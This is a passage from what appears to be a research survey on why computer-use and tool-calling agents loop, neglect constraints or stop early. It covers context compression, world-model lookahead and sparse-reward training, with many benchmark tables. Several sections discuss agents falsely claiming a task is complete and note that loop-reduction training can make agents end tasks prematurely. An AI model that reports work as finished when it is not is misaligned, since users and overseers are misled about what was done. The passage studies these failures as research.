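| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current screenshot | 327 | 2.45 | 62.5% |
| Current screenshot and last four actions | 408 | 2.70 | 66.0% |
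| The same, with irrelevant elements removed from the screenshot | 408 | 2.70 | 68.8% |
| Current screenshot, last four screenshots and actions | 1,551 | 11.90 | 69.0% |

Including the four past actions raised the score by 3.5 percentage points and used 81 tokens. Including the four past screenshots raised it another 3 points but used 1,143 more tokens. Removing clutter from the current screenshot helped almost as much as adding the old ones. The test scores each step separately against a recorded sequence, so it can't show whether a longer history prevents loops.

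Large desktop screenshots can use far more tokens. Shao and colleagues, who collected defects in open-source agents, documented a tool that kept 20 screenshots. Together, the screenshots used an estimated 255,503 tokens, but the model's limit was 199,000. At nearly 12,800 tokens per screenshot, compared with fewer than 300 in the phone test, only 15 would fit.

Text also accumulates. When it exceeds a limit, the harness can drop the oldest entries or have a model summarise them. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write the process as

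$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \bar z_{t+1} & \text{if } |\bar z_{t+1}| \le B \\ C(\bar z_{t+1}; B) & \text{if } |\bar z_{t+1}| > B \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar z_{t+1}$ is the agent's current context with its latest action and observation added, $B$ is the token limit, and $C$ is the method that shortens the context. Because each new summary starts from the previous one, a detail that one summary omits stays lost unless the agent looks it up again.

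A third option is to keep notes outside the prompt, such as a searchable log or a list of finished subtasks. The notes can hold much more than the prompt, but the agent or the harness has to find the relevant entry when it is needed.

The first premise is therefore true of many harnesses, and for screenshots it is hard to avoid.

### What agents lose when their history shrinks

The most direct evidence from a computer-use agent comes from *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025), which varied how many past screenshots the open model GUI-Owl-7B received. The model's performance on OSWorld-Verified rose steadily with that number. The paper's explanation is that the model interprets changes by comparing successive screens, and that extra screenshots help it correct persistent mistakes. The comparison measures task success, so it doesn't show which failures became rarer.

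Studies of text-based agents separate the effects more clearly. Min and colleagues used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps by sending them commands. The apps keep their data, so an agent can retrieve almost anything that drops out of its context. If compressing the context only removed facts, the main effect should be a few extra lookups.

The researchers stopped runs at 590 points where the harness had compressed the history. They restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, sometimes with the latest part of its history in full and sometimes with a summary of it. On the first action, agents given the summary made 0.108 more errors on average than agents given the full version, or about one extra error in every nine continuations. Repeated lookups increased by only 0.031 on the first action, then rose on the second. The starting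 states were identical, so the summary caused these differences.

A further test measured how far recent events still influenced the agent's next action. The researchers sampled actions with different versions of the history and compared them with the actions chosen when the agent had everything. On a scale where 0 means identical choices and 1 means no overlap, the difference was 0.149 when the latest events stayed in full, 0.233 when a summary replaced them, and 0.289 when they were missing. The summary therefore preserved only

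$$\frac{0.289 - 0.233}{0.289 - 0.149} = 40\%$$

of the effect of keeping those events in full. Min and colleagues could not fully separate the possible reasons, which are that the summary left something out, distorted it, or contained it in a form that the agent did not use.

Compression also made the agent less likely to stop. The researchers resampled the last decision before a run had ended. With a summary and a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the agent chose to end the task in 44.6% of samples, compared with 66.6% when it had the full history. A poor summary can therefore make an agent continue after it should have stopped. The test provides no evidence that compression causes the opposite error, false completion, but it covers only points where a run had ended, not points where the agent still had work to do.

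Some summaries lead to more errors and repeats than others. The researchers compared pairs of summaries to find which led to fewer, then had a model rewrite the summarising instructions accordingly. The table shows the share of 168 test tasks that agents solved, averaged over two runs. Where the harness shortened the history, the limit was 4,096 tokens.

| Treatment of history | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi-K2.7-Code |
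| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| Drop the oldest entries | 63.7% | 58.3% |
| Summarise with standard instructions | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Summarise with rewritten instructions | 77.1% | 84.5% |

With the same model and limit, better instructions recovered all the performance that Kimi-K2.7-Code had lost to compression. Kimi did slightly better than with the full history, but that difference may be due to chance. MiniMax-M3 recovered less than half of its loss. Kimi did worse with standard summaries than with old entries dropped, perhaps because dropping them leaves the most recent steps intact.

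*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that most compressions added a little extra work, while a small number did severe damage. In repeated AppWorld runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, tighter context limits reduced how reliably agents solved a task much more than their ability to solve it at all. The second premise is therefore sometimes true, because the harness occasionally removes something the task depends on, though agents can do without most of what it removes.

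### Loops with and without the record

Chen and colleagues tested the second premise for loops, counting a loop when an agent repeats a call and gets the same result. Their main agent was Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools. Summarising the history at 4,096 tokens raised the share of runs with a loop from 29.0% to 57.3%, and summarising at 2,048 tokens raised it to 64.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose similarly, from 33.1% to 61.9%, on tasks long enough to trigger compression. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of runs with or without summarising.

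To isolate the cause, the researchers took 300 points at which the agent was about to act and prepared two versions of the history, one with the agent's last completed call and its result and one without them. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included it and 48.8% when it didn't. Gumaan also found that deleting failed calls made repetition much more common.

A one-line note of a call and its result worked almost as well as the original record at preventing repeated calls. At 150 points where an agent had looped, it repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with the note, and 43.3% with neither. A harness could therefore discard much of a long output and keep most of the protection against repeating the call.

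The agent still looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history, whereas the third premise implies that restoring the record would end the loops. Under compression, it looped in 57.3% of runs. In 25.2% of runs, it repeated at least one call whose full text was still in the context. In the other 32.1%, the harness had summarised every call that the agent repeated. Limited storage can therefore explain at most a little over half of the looping runs under compression. In the rest, the agent failed at least once to use a record it still had.

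A small risk at each step may explain why loops persist. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of a useless repeat at every step, the chance of at least one in twelve steps would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.033)^{12} \approx 33\%$$

The full-history agent averaged about twelve steps and looped in 29.0% of runs. The match is rough because the 3.3% figure comes from compressed histories and covers only the most recent call.

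Chen and colleagues also tried summaries designed to preserve past actions. The agent looped in 52.0% of runs with a trace of every executed call and in 62.7% with a ledger of attempted actions, neither far from the 57.3% with ordinary summaries. They then added a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. The agent still proposed at least one repeat in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and solved almost the same number of tasks.

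### An applied filter and a focused search box

*ProBench* describes the same problem in phone agents. The harness gives the agent records of past operations along with the current screenshot. In one task, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to find apartments in New York City and filter for three bedrooms. It applied the filter correctly, then kept clicking the filter button until the run failed.

The agent had a record of its clicks, so forgetting them does not explain the loop. However, that record may not show whether the filter took effect. The agent could have ignored its history, or misread the screen and thought the earlier clicks had failed. *ProBench* also reports agents repeatedly clicking a search box that was already selected, because the screen looks much the same before and after the first click. In that case, a note that the box was ready for typing would help more than another copy of the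 screenshot.

The benchmark's limit of five identical operations ended about 45% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed tasks and 36% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's, based on combining two of its published percentages. These shares include every kind of repetition, such as an agent clicking beside the same button five times, so they do not measure how often agents ignore their history.

Telling a model to pay attention to its history does not reliably fix these failures. *History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* (2025) found that a prompt forcing the model to do so could lower performance, but that training it to reason about earlier steps improved its results on phone and web tasks. This is consistent with the failures coming from how the model uses its history.

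### Training an agent on its own loops

DeLoop, the training method that Chen and colleagues propose, changes how an agent uses its history without giving it more history. The researchers let an agent attempt practice tasks, and then they search the records for loops. In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. Later it marked the server and moved on.

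In the pair of examples from this run, the repeated search is the rejected action $y^-$ and marking the server is the preferred action $y^+$. Both go with the history $x$ that came before the repeated search. The preferred action is always the first later one that is neither a loop nor the same call, so no person or model has to judge which action is better. The agent doesn't have to solve the task, and 82.6% of the pairs came from failed runs.

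The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The quantity falls as the model comes to favour the preferred action over the loop more strongly than the original did. The table shows results on new CodeGym tasks, with the same 4,096-token limit before and after training.

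| Model | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

All four models looped less after training than their untrained versions did with the full history. Training also cut Qwen3-32B's loop rate from 25.0% to 11.7% and raised its success rate from 46.3% to 51.3% when the history was complete. Because nothing was missing from the history, that improvement must come from a change in the model's behaviour.

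Training raised the smaller models' success rates only slightly, partly because they sometimes avoid loops by ending the task. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 250 histories that ended just before a loop. Training reduced repeats from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the model was no more likely to choose the action that had originally broken the loop. Instead, it ended the task in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

Ending early was often harmless on CodeGym. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained model answered within four steps on average and solved 30.1% of runs, the same share as the untrained model, which took 13 steps. But a computer-use agent that learned to end early might loop less and falsely report completion more often. The study did not test this on a graphical desktop.

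### Screenshots from other tasks

Some systems also give agents examples from past work. Choi, Ko and colleagues tested this on OSWorld with GPT-5.4-mini in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026). At each step, the harness retrieved full screenshots from earlier work on similar tasks. A model judge then labelled failures using four categories, and one run could have several labels.

| Failure type | What goes wrong | No stored screenshots | Full stored screenshots |
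| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive failure | The agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether it has succeeded | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| Visual state misunderstanding | The agent misreads the current screen | 73.1% | 69.6% |
| Hidden operation blindness | The agent misses an operation that requires a menu, shortcut or other hidden control | 67.1% | 78.8% |
| Grounding error | The agent chooses the right target but misses it | 27.5% | 36.1% |

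The screenshots helped agents understand where they were in a task but made them worse at finding and hitting controls. Choi and colleagues attribute the harm to irrelevant parts of the stored images, which distract the model. The cognitive failure category includes both assuming that a failed action worked and stopping too early, so its decline does not show whether outcome blindness or false completion became rarer.

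The researchers also built a system that stores only the part of the screen where an action took effect. It reduced all four types of failure compared with having no memory, and its success rate was a third higher than with full screenshots. The system also splits tasks into subtasks and keeps separate examples of recovering from errors, so the smaller images may not be the only cause of the improvement.

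These experiments add examples from other tasks but restore nothing the agent lost from its own attempt, so they are a weak test of the third premise. They do show that extra visual memory can cause new mistakes.

### A record of progress outside the prompt

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a written record of the task outside the agent's working context. The record lists requirements, files and facts, and marks each one as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. A manager model reads the record and assigns one subtask. An executor carries it out with a fresh context, without the full history of earlier subtasks. An auditor then inspects the result without changing it, and the manager updates the record from the auditor's report.

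| Benchmark | Model | Original setup | LongHorizon-Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WeaveBench (screen and command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, all 108 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of memory, because the new system adds the record, the fresh contexts and the auditor all at once. On OSWorld 2.0, it could also use the command line, while the Qwen baseline took one screen action at a time. The gains there were six more tasks for Qwen and five for Claude. The WeaveBench comparison is fairer because both systems used the same model and underlying agent program, but the new system used 2.3 times as many tokens. More computation can't explain the gain on Terminal-Bench, where the new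 system used 24% fewer tokens.

Individual runs suggest how the record helps. In one WeaveBench task, the original agent recognised that a dialog in the network program Wireshark had stopped responding, but it kept returning to it for more than 400 steps and scored 0.59. The new harness recorded the failed interaction and the evidence still missing. Later executors went straight to that evidence, and the score rose to 0.92. The original agent had already identified the problem, so it failed at retrieving or using that information. The successful executors had less history to work from, and the important part had been selected for them.

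In another task, the agent had to take screenshots of a spreadsheet's errors before repairing them. The original agent started the repair too soon and scored 0.45. With the new harness, which listed the missing screenshots as a pending requirement, the agent took them first and scored 0.87. A written list of requirements could plausibly prevent this kind of constraint neglect, but the auditor also checked the screenshots, so the list may not explain the whole improvement.

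### Storage, retrieval or use

The evidence that storage faults cause failures is strongest for loops. Removing the record of a call makes a text agent far more likely to repeat it, and results from GUI-Owl-7B suggest that past screenshots matter to desktop agents as well. But agents also loop when they have a complete history, and training can reduce loops without giving them more history, so a substantial part of the problem is how agents use the history they have.

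Limited memory mostly does not explain outcome blindness, because the evidence that an action failed is usually on the current screen. Memory matters when an agent has to compare that screen with the previous one, but even a harness that keeps only three past screenshots allows this.

The case that limited memory causes false completion is weak too. The OSWorld pipeline made some false claims of completion within ten steps, before much history had built up. Its claims were less reliable after long runs, but this could be due to either lost information or harder tasks.

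Constraint neglect can involve any of the three. The errors in the expense claim may be a storage fault. In the purchase-order task, the changed rules remained in the chat channel, so an agent that missed them had a retrieval problem. Agents working for blind users changed a font but not its size even though the harness had just repeated the full command, so a larger memory would not have helped.

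## Do weak world models explain the failures?

An agent that remembers every step can still press the wrong button because it doesn't know what the button will do. Another common explanation therefore blames weak world models: agents fail because they are poor at predicting the effects of their actions. The argument has four premises:

1. To choose a good action, an agent must predict what each option will do.
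2. Current models predict changes to an interface poorly.
3. Without an expectation, an agent cannot notice that an action has failed.
4. Better prediction would therefore reduce loops and false completion.

Most studies give an agent predictions and measure how many more tasks it completes. Their results are much more relevant to the first two premises than to the last two.

### Choosing an action by its predicted result

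At each step, the agent's model proposes several actions $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(K)}$. A world model $W$, which may be the same model with a different prompt, predicts the screen that each would produce. A judge $V$ scores the predictions against the goal $g$, and the harness carries out the action with the best score:

$$\hat o^{(k)} = W(o_t, a^{(k)}), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_{a^{(k)}} V(g, o_t, a^{(k)}, \hat o^{(k)})$$

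Suppose a user wants page numbers in a document, and the agent is considering three menus. The world model predicts that Insert will show entries for images, tables and page numbers, that Format will show font and paragraph settings, and that Tools will show the spelling checker. The judge scores each prediction four times, giving 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track and 0 otherwise. Insert gets 0.5 every time. Format gets 0.5 once and 0 three times, for an average of 0.125, and Tools gets 0 every time. The agent opens Insert, takes a real screenshot and repeats the process from there.

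The screen doesn't show what a closed menu contains, so the world model needs prior information about the program. If it wrongly predicts that page numbers are under Format, the judge may choose that menu.

Predicting an action's result is safer than trying the action when the agent cannot undo it, as with placing an order. The prediction can take several forms. *MobileWorldBench* (2025) uses a description of what will change, which a judge can score without an image of the next screen. *MobileDreamer* (2026) notes that descriptions lose the positions of buttons, while generated images take a lot of computation and often get fine details wrong. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), which covers desktop software, first describes the change and then generates the new screenshot. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) makes the prediction in the model's internal representation, without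 generating an image, and reports better results than plain agents and systems that generate screens.

### The first web agents with world models

The best-known evidence for the second premise is in *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024). They gave four models, all leading ones at the time, a web page and an action, then asked which of two pages would follow. The wrong option was a similar page from the same run. The models were right 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

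The researchers also asked models to pick the correct action from ten options. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% to 73% when it could see the page each action led to. Accurate information about outcomes can therefore improve a choice, which supports the first premise.

Chae and colleagues then trained a small model to describe how web pages change and used it to choose actions. At about the same time, *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, which used GPT-4o to predict the results of possible actions and score them. Both systems completed more tasks than agents that acted without looking ahead.

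| System and agent model | Benchmark | Without lookahead | With lookahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chae and colleagues, GPT-4o | WebArena | 12.8% | 16.6% |
| Chae and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | WebArena | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o | VisualWebArena | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o | Online-Mind2Web | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o | Mind2Web-Live | 20.2% | 25.0% |

Lookahead gives an agent predictions, but also several candidate actions and a judge to compare them. Chae and colleagues separated the effect of the predictions from the rest on 200 WebArena tasks. The agent solved 18.0% of the tasks when the judge saw no predictions and 22.0%, or eight more tasks, when it saw predictions from the trained world model. Predictions from GPT-4o-mini, which had not been trained as a world model, did not help (17.5%).

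The researchers also sorted 50 faulty predictions by type. In 42%, the world model invented something, such as a product the shop did not sell. In another 26%, it was wrong about how part of a page worked. For example, it predicted that a search would succeed although the agent had not cleared the old text from the search box. Another 24% were correct but too vague to be useful.

### Newer world models on phone tasks

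These scores come from 2024 models. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested two newer world models, Code2World and gWorld, on the 116 phone tasks of AndroidWorld. Code2World writes code that a program can render as the predicted screen. Three models proposed the actions, and a separate model judged the predicted screens.

The researchers also trained a "direct ranker", which scores each proposed action based on the goal and the current screen, without predicting anything. It learned from recorded phone tasks which proposals matched the action taken. The table shows average success over three runs.

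| Model proposing actions | No lookahead | Code2World | gWorld | Direct ranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 18.1% | 25.3% | 25.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9% | 27.6% | 31.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.8% | 42.2% | 41.7% | 46.6% |

Both world models helped the weaker agents but added only about a point to the strongest. The direct ranker did better than both with every agent. It had special training and the judges of predicted screens did not, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of prediction. It does show, contrary to the first premise, that an agent can choose well without predicting a screen, though the ranker might still have learned something about consequences internally.

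For a fairer test, Tang and colleagues trained a second ranker in the same way but also gave it the predicted screens. They compared the two by AUROC, the chance that a matching action scores higher than a non-matching one. Adding the predictions changed AUROC by less than 0.001, whereas the direct ranker's AUROC had been 0.17 to 0.18 higher than that of the agent's own confidence. The test used recorded steps, and the researchers caution that better ranking does not always lead to more completed tasks.

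Predictions can also make choices worse. On 3,000 recorded steps, Claude Opus 4.8 used predicted screens to override the agent's first choice 797 times. Of these overrides, 366 changed whether the action matched the recorded one. The net gain was 2.5 percentage points, or about 75 steps, so roughly 220 of the 366 helped and 145 did harm. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged the same predictions, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. In 14 Korean apps that the direct ranker had never seen, ranking actions by the agent's own confidence was more accurate than using any judge with predicted screens.

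Results on MiniWob, a set of simple web tasks, were mixed. With Qwen3-VL-8B proposing actions, lookahead scored 38.9% and the direct ranker 32.0%. With the larger Qwen3-VL-235B, the ranker scored 44.4% and lookahead 40.8%, which was worse than the agent alone.

### Giving an agent the real future

The predictions in these studies may not have been accurate enough. Some errors are unavoidable because different states can produce the same screen, which *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) calls state aliasing. For example, an unsaved document can look the same as a saved one, so a world model given only the screen cannot reliably predict whether closing the document will bring up a warning.

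In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by showing the judge the real results of proposed actions. At each step, they made three copies of the virtual machine, including its memory and disk, tried a different proposed action on each, and gave the judge the resulting screenshots. The agent could continue on each copy, so the judge saw up to three steps ahead. The agent then performed only the first action of the chosen series on the real machine. The screens on the copies and the real machine differed in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly because of changing web content.

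The researchers tested whether this foresight still helped an agent that had instructions for its task. They paired 360 OSWorld-Verified tasks with tutorials. For 110 tasks, they found a tutorial online and confirmed that a person could complete the task by following it. For the other 250, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the web and wrote tutorials that nobody checked. The researchers also used 169 tasks from ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific software, with tutorials that Gemini wrote.

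In each test, one model both proposed the actions and judged them. The table shows average success on the OSWorld tasks over three runs, with a 50-step limit. When the judge could look ahead, it saw two steps. The same model generated the text predictions using a method called R-WoM.

| Tutorial | What the judge sees of the future | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
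| No | Nothing | 32.5% | 47.4% | 65.1% |
| No | Text predictions | Not reported | 49.4% | Not reported |
| No | Real screenshots | Not reported | 50.6% | Not reported |
| Yes | Nothing | 46.8% | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| Yes | Text predictions | 39.4% | 51.5% | 70.2% |
| Yes | Real screenshots | 45.6% | 57.7% | 70.1% |

For Qwen3-VL-32B without a tutorial, seeing the real future added 3.2 points, or about 12 tasks. A tutorial added 10 points, and seeing the future as well added only 0.3 more. Looking three steps ahead gave slightly higher scores, but the gain over the tutorial alone was not statistically significant for any of the three models. Scores varied by up to several points between runs, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

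The results on ScienceBoard were similar. A tutorial raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate from 18.3% to 40.2%, and foresight in the form of three steps of real screenshots brought it to 42.4%. Qwen3.8-27B's rate rose from 30.4% to 48.3% with the tutorial and to 49.9% with the screenshots. Neither gain from foresight was significant.

Text predictions lowered the scores of the two Qwen3-VL models that had tutorials. Nguyen and colleagues read more than 30 of these predictions and found descriptions that were wrong or lacked the detail to help. Prediction quality therefore matters, as the second premise suggests. But replacing the predictions with the truth mostly removed the harm and brought little further improvement.

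The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is the judge's limited ability to use information about the future. All three models came from one family, and none had training in comparing futures. Larger models or trained judges might benefit more. The result also applies to agents with a tutorial for the exact task. Most users do not provide one, but an agent could ask a model with web search to write it. On the 110 tasks that had both kinds of tutorial, Gemini's tutorials worked as well as those that people had checked.

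### Prediction or knowledge of the application

The large gain from tutorials suggests that the agents mainly lacked knowledge of the software. The tutorial helped most when the model that proposed actions could read it. With 50 steps, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 47.4% without a tutorial, 47.9% when only the judge had it, 55.4% when only the proposing model had it, and 57.4% when both did.

A world model can compare the actions an agent proposes, but it cannot supply one that is missing. In the recorded phone steps that Tang and colleagues used, the agent's first choice matched the recorded action 43.8% of the time. At least one of up to three proposals matched 56.1% of the time, so even perfect selection among them could not have exceeded that rate. A tutorial can supply the missing action, much as *VLAA-GUI*'s search tool does when it finds instructions for unfamiliar software.

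Foresight can still help when the instructions have gaps. One ScienceBoard task was to travel to Neptune in the astronomy program Celestia, with a limit of five steps. According to the tutorial, the agent could select Neptune in a list and then press G, right-click or double-click. But G works only if the agent has first clicked on the main view, which the tutorial didn't mention. The agent without foresight pressed G, which failed, and it ran out of steps before trying the alternatives. The agent with foresight tried all three on copies of the machine, saw that only the right-click brought up the necessary command, and finished in four steps.

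The copies worked here as a safe place to experiment. An ordinary world model would have needed to contain the fact, omitted from the tutorial, that pressing G starts the trip to Neptune only when the main view has keyboard focus. Predicting what an unfamiliar program will do therefore depends largely on knowledge of that program.

Some of the gain from tutorials, however, may come from better planning rather than added knowledge, because each tutorial applied to a specific task and also gave the agent a plan. The study does not separate the two effects. Gemini's tutorials also drew on web searches and a model other than the agent.

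### Loops and false completion with the future in view

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to testing the fourth premise. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify 2,116 failed OSWorld runs in which the judge had seen real future screenshots. The most common problem was misjudging whether the task was complete, which often led the agent to stop too early. The second most common was misjudging progress, and in those runs the judge often chose the same failed action again. Gemini's labels matched the researchers' own on 90% of a small hand-labeled sample.

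False completion and repetition therefore persist even when an agent can see what its actions will do. In one run, the agent had to raise the minimum number of undo steps in a settings window. The judge noted that earlier scrolling had not revealed the setting, and the future screenshot showed no progress. The judge still chose to scroll again, although its prompt included a rule against repeating recent actions when the screen had not changed.

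In another run, the user wanted to reopen the last closed browser tab. The agent used the correct keyboard shortcut, then chose it again instead of finishing. The judge had rejected the option to finish because it "does nothing and is not useful."

This second case points to a general limit of lookahead. Declaring a task done does not change the screen, so the judge has no future screenshot to inspect. Like any completion check, it has to decide from the current screen and the history whether the work is complete. Better predictions may show that another action would still make progress, but they cannot directly show that a completion claim is false.

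The third premise has had even less testing. WebDreamer uses its predictions to choose an action, then takes a new screenshot and makes new proposals. It never compares the result with its prediction, so its higher scores are not evidence that predictions help an agent notice failures. An agent can also recognise many failures without a prediction, for instance by reading an error message or comparing the screens before and after a click. A prediction should help most when the screen changes, but in the wrong way.

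Training agents to predict within their own reasoning might work better than adding a separate world model. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes VAGEN, a system that rewards a model for estimating the current state and predicting the next one as it reasons. The survey reports that this improves performance. An agent trained this way would at least have a prediction to compare with the result of its action.

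None of these studies reports how often the same agent loops or falsely claims completion with and without a world model. Nguyen and colleagues classified only failures that occurred with foresight, so their counts cannot show whether either behaviour became rarer. WebDreamer's harness also ends a run when an action repeats more than three times, which would hide longer loops. The last step of the argument, that better prediction leads to fewer loops and false completions, is therefore untested.

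## Do sparse rewards explain the failures?

Agents still repeated failed actions and stopped too early even when they could see the real results of the actions they could choose. They may have learned these habits in training, where developers often score an attempt only at the end, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Such a score doesn't show which steps helped, so training may reinforce useless clicks along with useful ones. An agent also gets no reward for admitting that a task is unfinished. If sparse rewards cause the failures, agents that receive feedback on each step should loop less and make fewer false claims.

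### From imitation to a final reward

Training often begins with imitation. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common method, filtered behaviour cloning. Developers collect attempts by people, a stronger model or the agent itself, keep the successful ones, and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and actions at every step. Successful attempts can include redundant actions, as *StainFlow* (2026) notes, so the model may learn those too. It learns nothing about what to avoid, because the developers discard the failures.

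Reinforcement learning uses the agent's failures as well. In a popular method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times and training compares the results. According to *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026), a system called ARPO pioneered this method for long tasks on graphical interfaces. If attempt $i$ earns a final reward $R_i$, its advantage is

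$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The formula contains no step number, so every action in an attempt has the same advantage. Working out which actions contributed to the result is called the credit assignment problem.

### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose an agent tries eight times to change a browser setting and succeeds twice. One success takes ten steps. In the other, the agent opens and closes the wrong menu for 20 steps, then completes the task in ten. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so

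$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx 1.73, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

All 40 steps in the two successful attempts have an advantage of +1.73, including the 20 steps in loops. A correct click in a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58.

The failed attempts may contain the same loop, however. If the successes average $\bar n_s$ looped steps and the failures average $\bar n_f$, the advantages of all the looped steps add up to

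$$2(1.73)\,\bar n_s - 6(0.58)\,\bar n_f \approx 3.46\,(\bar n_s - \bar n_f)$$

Here $\bar n_s$ is 10. If the failures averaged 15 looped steps, the total would be about −17, and training would discourage the loop overall. A final reward can therefore reduce loops that make failure more likely, although the signal from eight attempts is noisy. A final reward does not discourage loops that waste steps without affecting the result.

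Some versions of GRPO also weaken the penalty for long loops. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of agent training, uses a formula that divides each attempt's contribution by its length. If all steps contain the same amount of text, a step in a failed 100-step attempt counts a tenth as much as a step in a failed 10-step attempt.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the group. This can happen often on hard tasks. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, measured an average success rate of 7.6% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld's spreadsheet tasks. If every task had that success rate, the share of groups without a success would be

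$$(1 - 0.076)^8 \approx 53\%$$

The real share is probably higher, because the agent almost never solves some of the tasks. The agent also learns nothing from a group of eight successes, so a harmless loop can survive in a task that it always completes. Developers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks of medium difficulty, as Alibaba does in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), or by reusing earlier successes, as ARPO does.

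### Whether this training creates loops

*RAGEN* is the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can make agents repetitive. Wang and colleagues trained text models with 0.5 billion parameters on three simple games and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop, the simulated shopping site. In a gambling game called Bandit, the model's reasoning was varied early in training but later repeated the same fixed phrases, a pattern the researchers call an Echo Trap. Performance on Bandit and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, improved at first and then collapsed.

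Outcomes often became less varied before performance collapsed. In Frozen Lake, a game on a slippery grid, the spread of rewards between attempts dropped at training step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. That run used PPO, a method that estimates a separate advantage for each token. The collapse did not occur when the researchers trained only on the half of the starting positions with the most varied outcomes.

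In the Echo Trap, the model reuses the same reasoning across many attempts, whereas a looping computer-use agent repeats an action within one attempt. Sparse rewards also may not be the main cause of the collapse, since PPO's finer estimates delayed it in some games but did not prevent it. Training on WebShop, the most realistic of the four settings, did not collapse with either PPO or GRPO.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce repetition. *PaperGuide* (2026) trained a text-based agent to read research papers. The number of times the agent made its most frequent identical tool call fell steadily during training. The agent often kept using the same search tool but changed the query, which this measure does not count as repetition.

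Loops can also arise without reinforcement learning. Pipis and colleagues trained small networks only to continue examples, and the networks still looped. Alibaba's report describes short action loops in Qwen-UI-Agent before its reinforcement learning began, and training on individual actions then corrected those loops. Sparse rewards therefore cannot be the only cause of loops, but they may be poor at removing existing ones.

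Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, the text-based agent in their memory experiments. They trained it in several ways, with its history summarised at 4,096 tokens. DeLoop, which needs no reward, reduced loops more than any of the alternatives in the table.

| Training | Runs with a loop |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.3% |
| GRPO, reward for matching a reference action exactly | 52.7% |
| GRPO, one loop reward per attempt | 47.3% |
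| Imitation, with examples weighted by looping | 42.3% |
| GRPO, penalty on each looping action | 15.0% |

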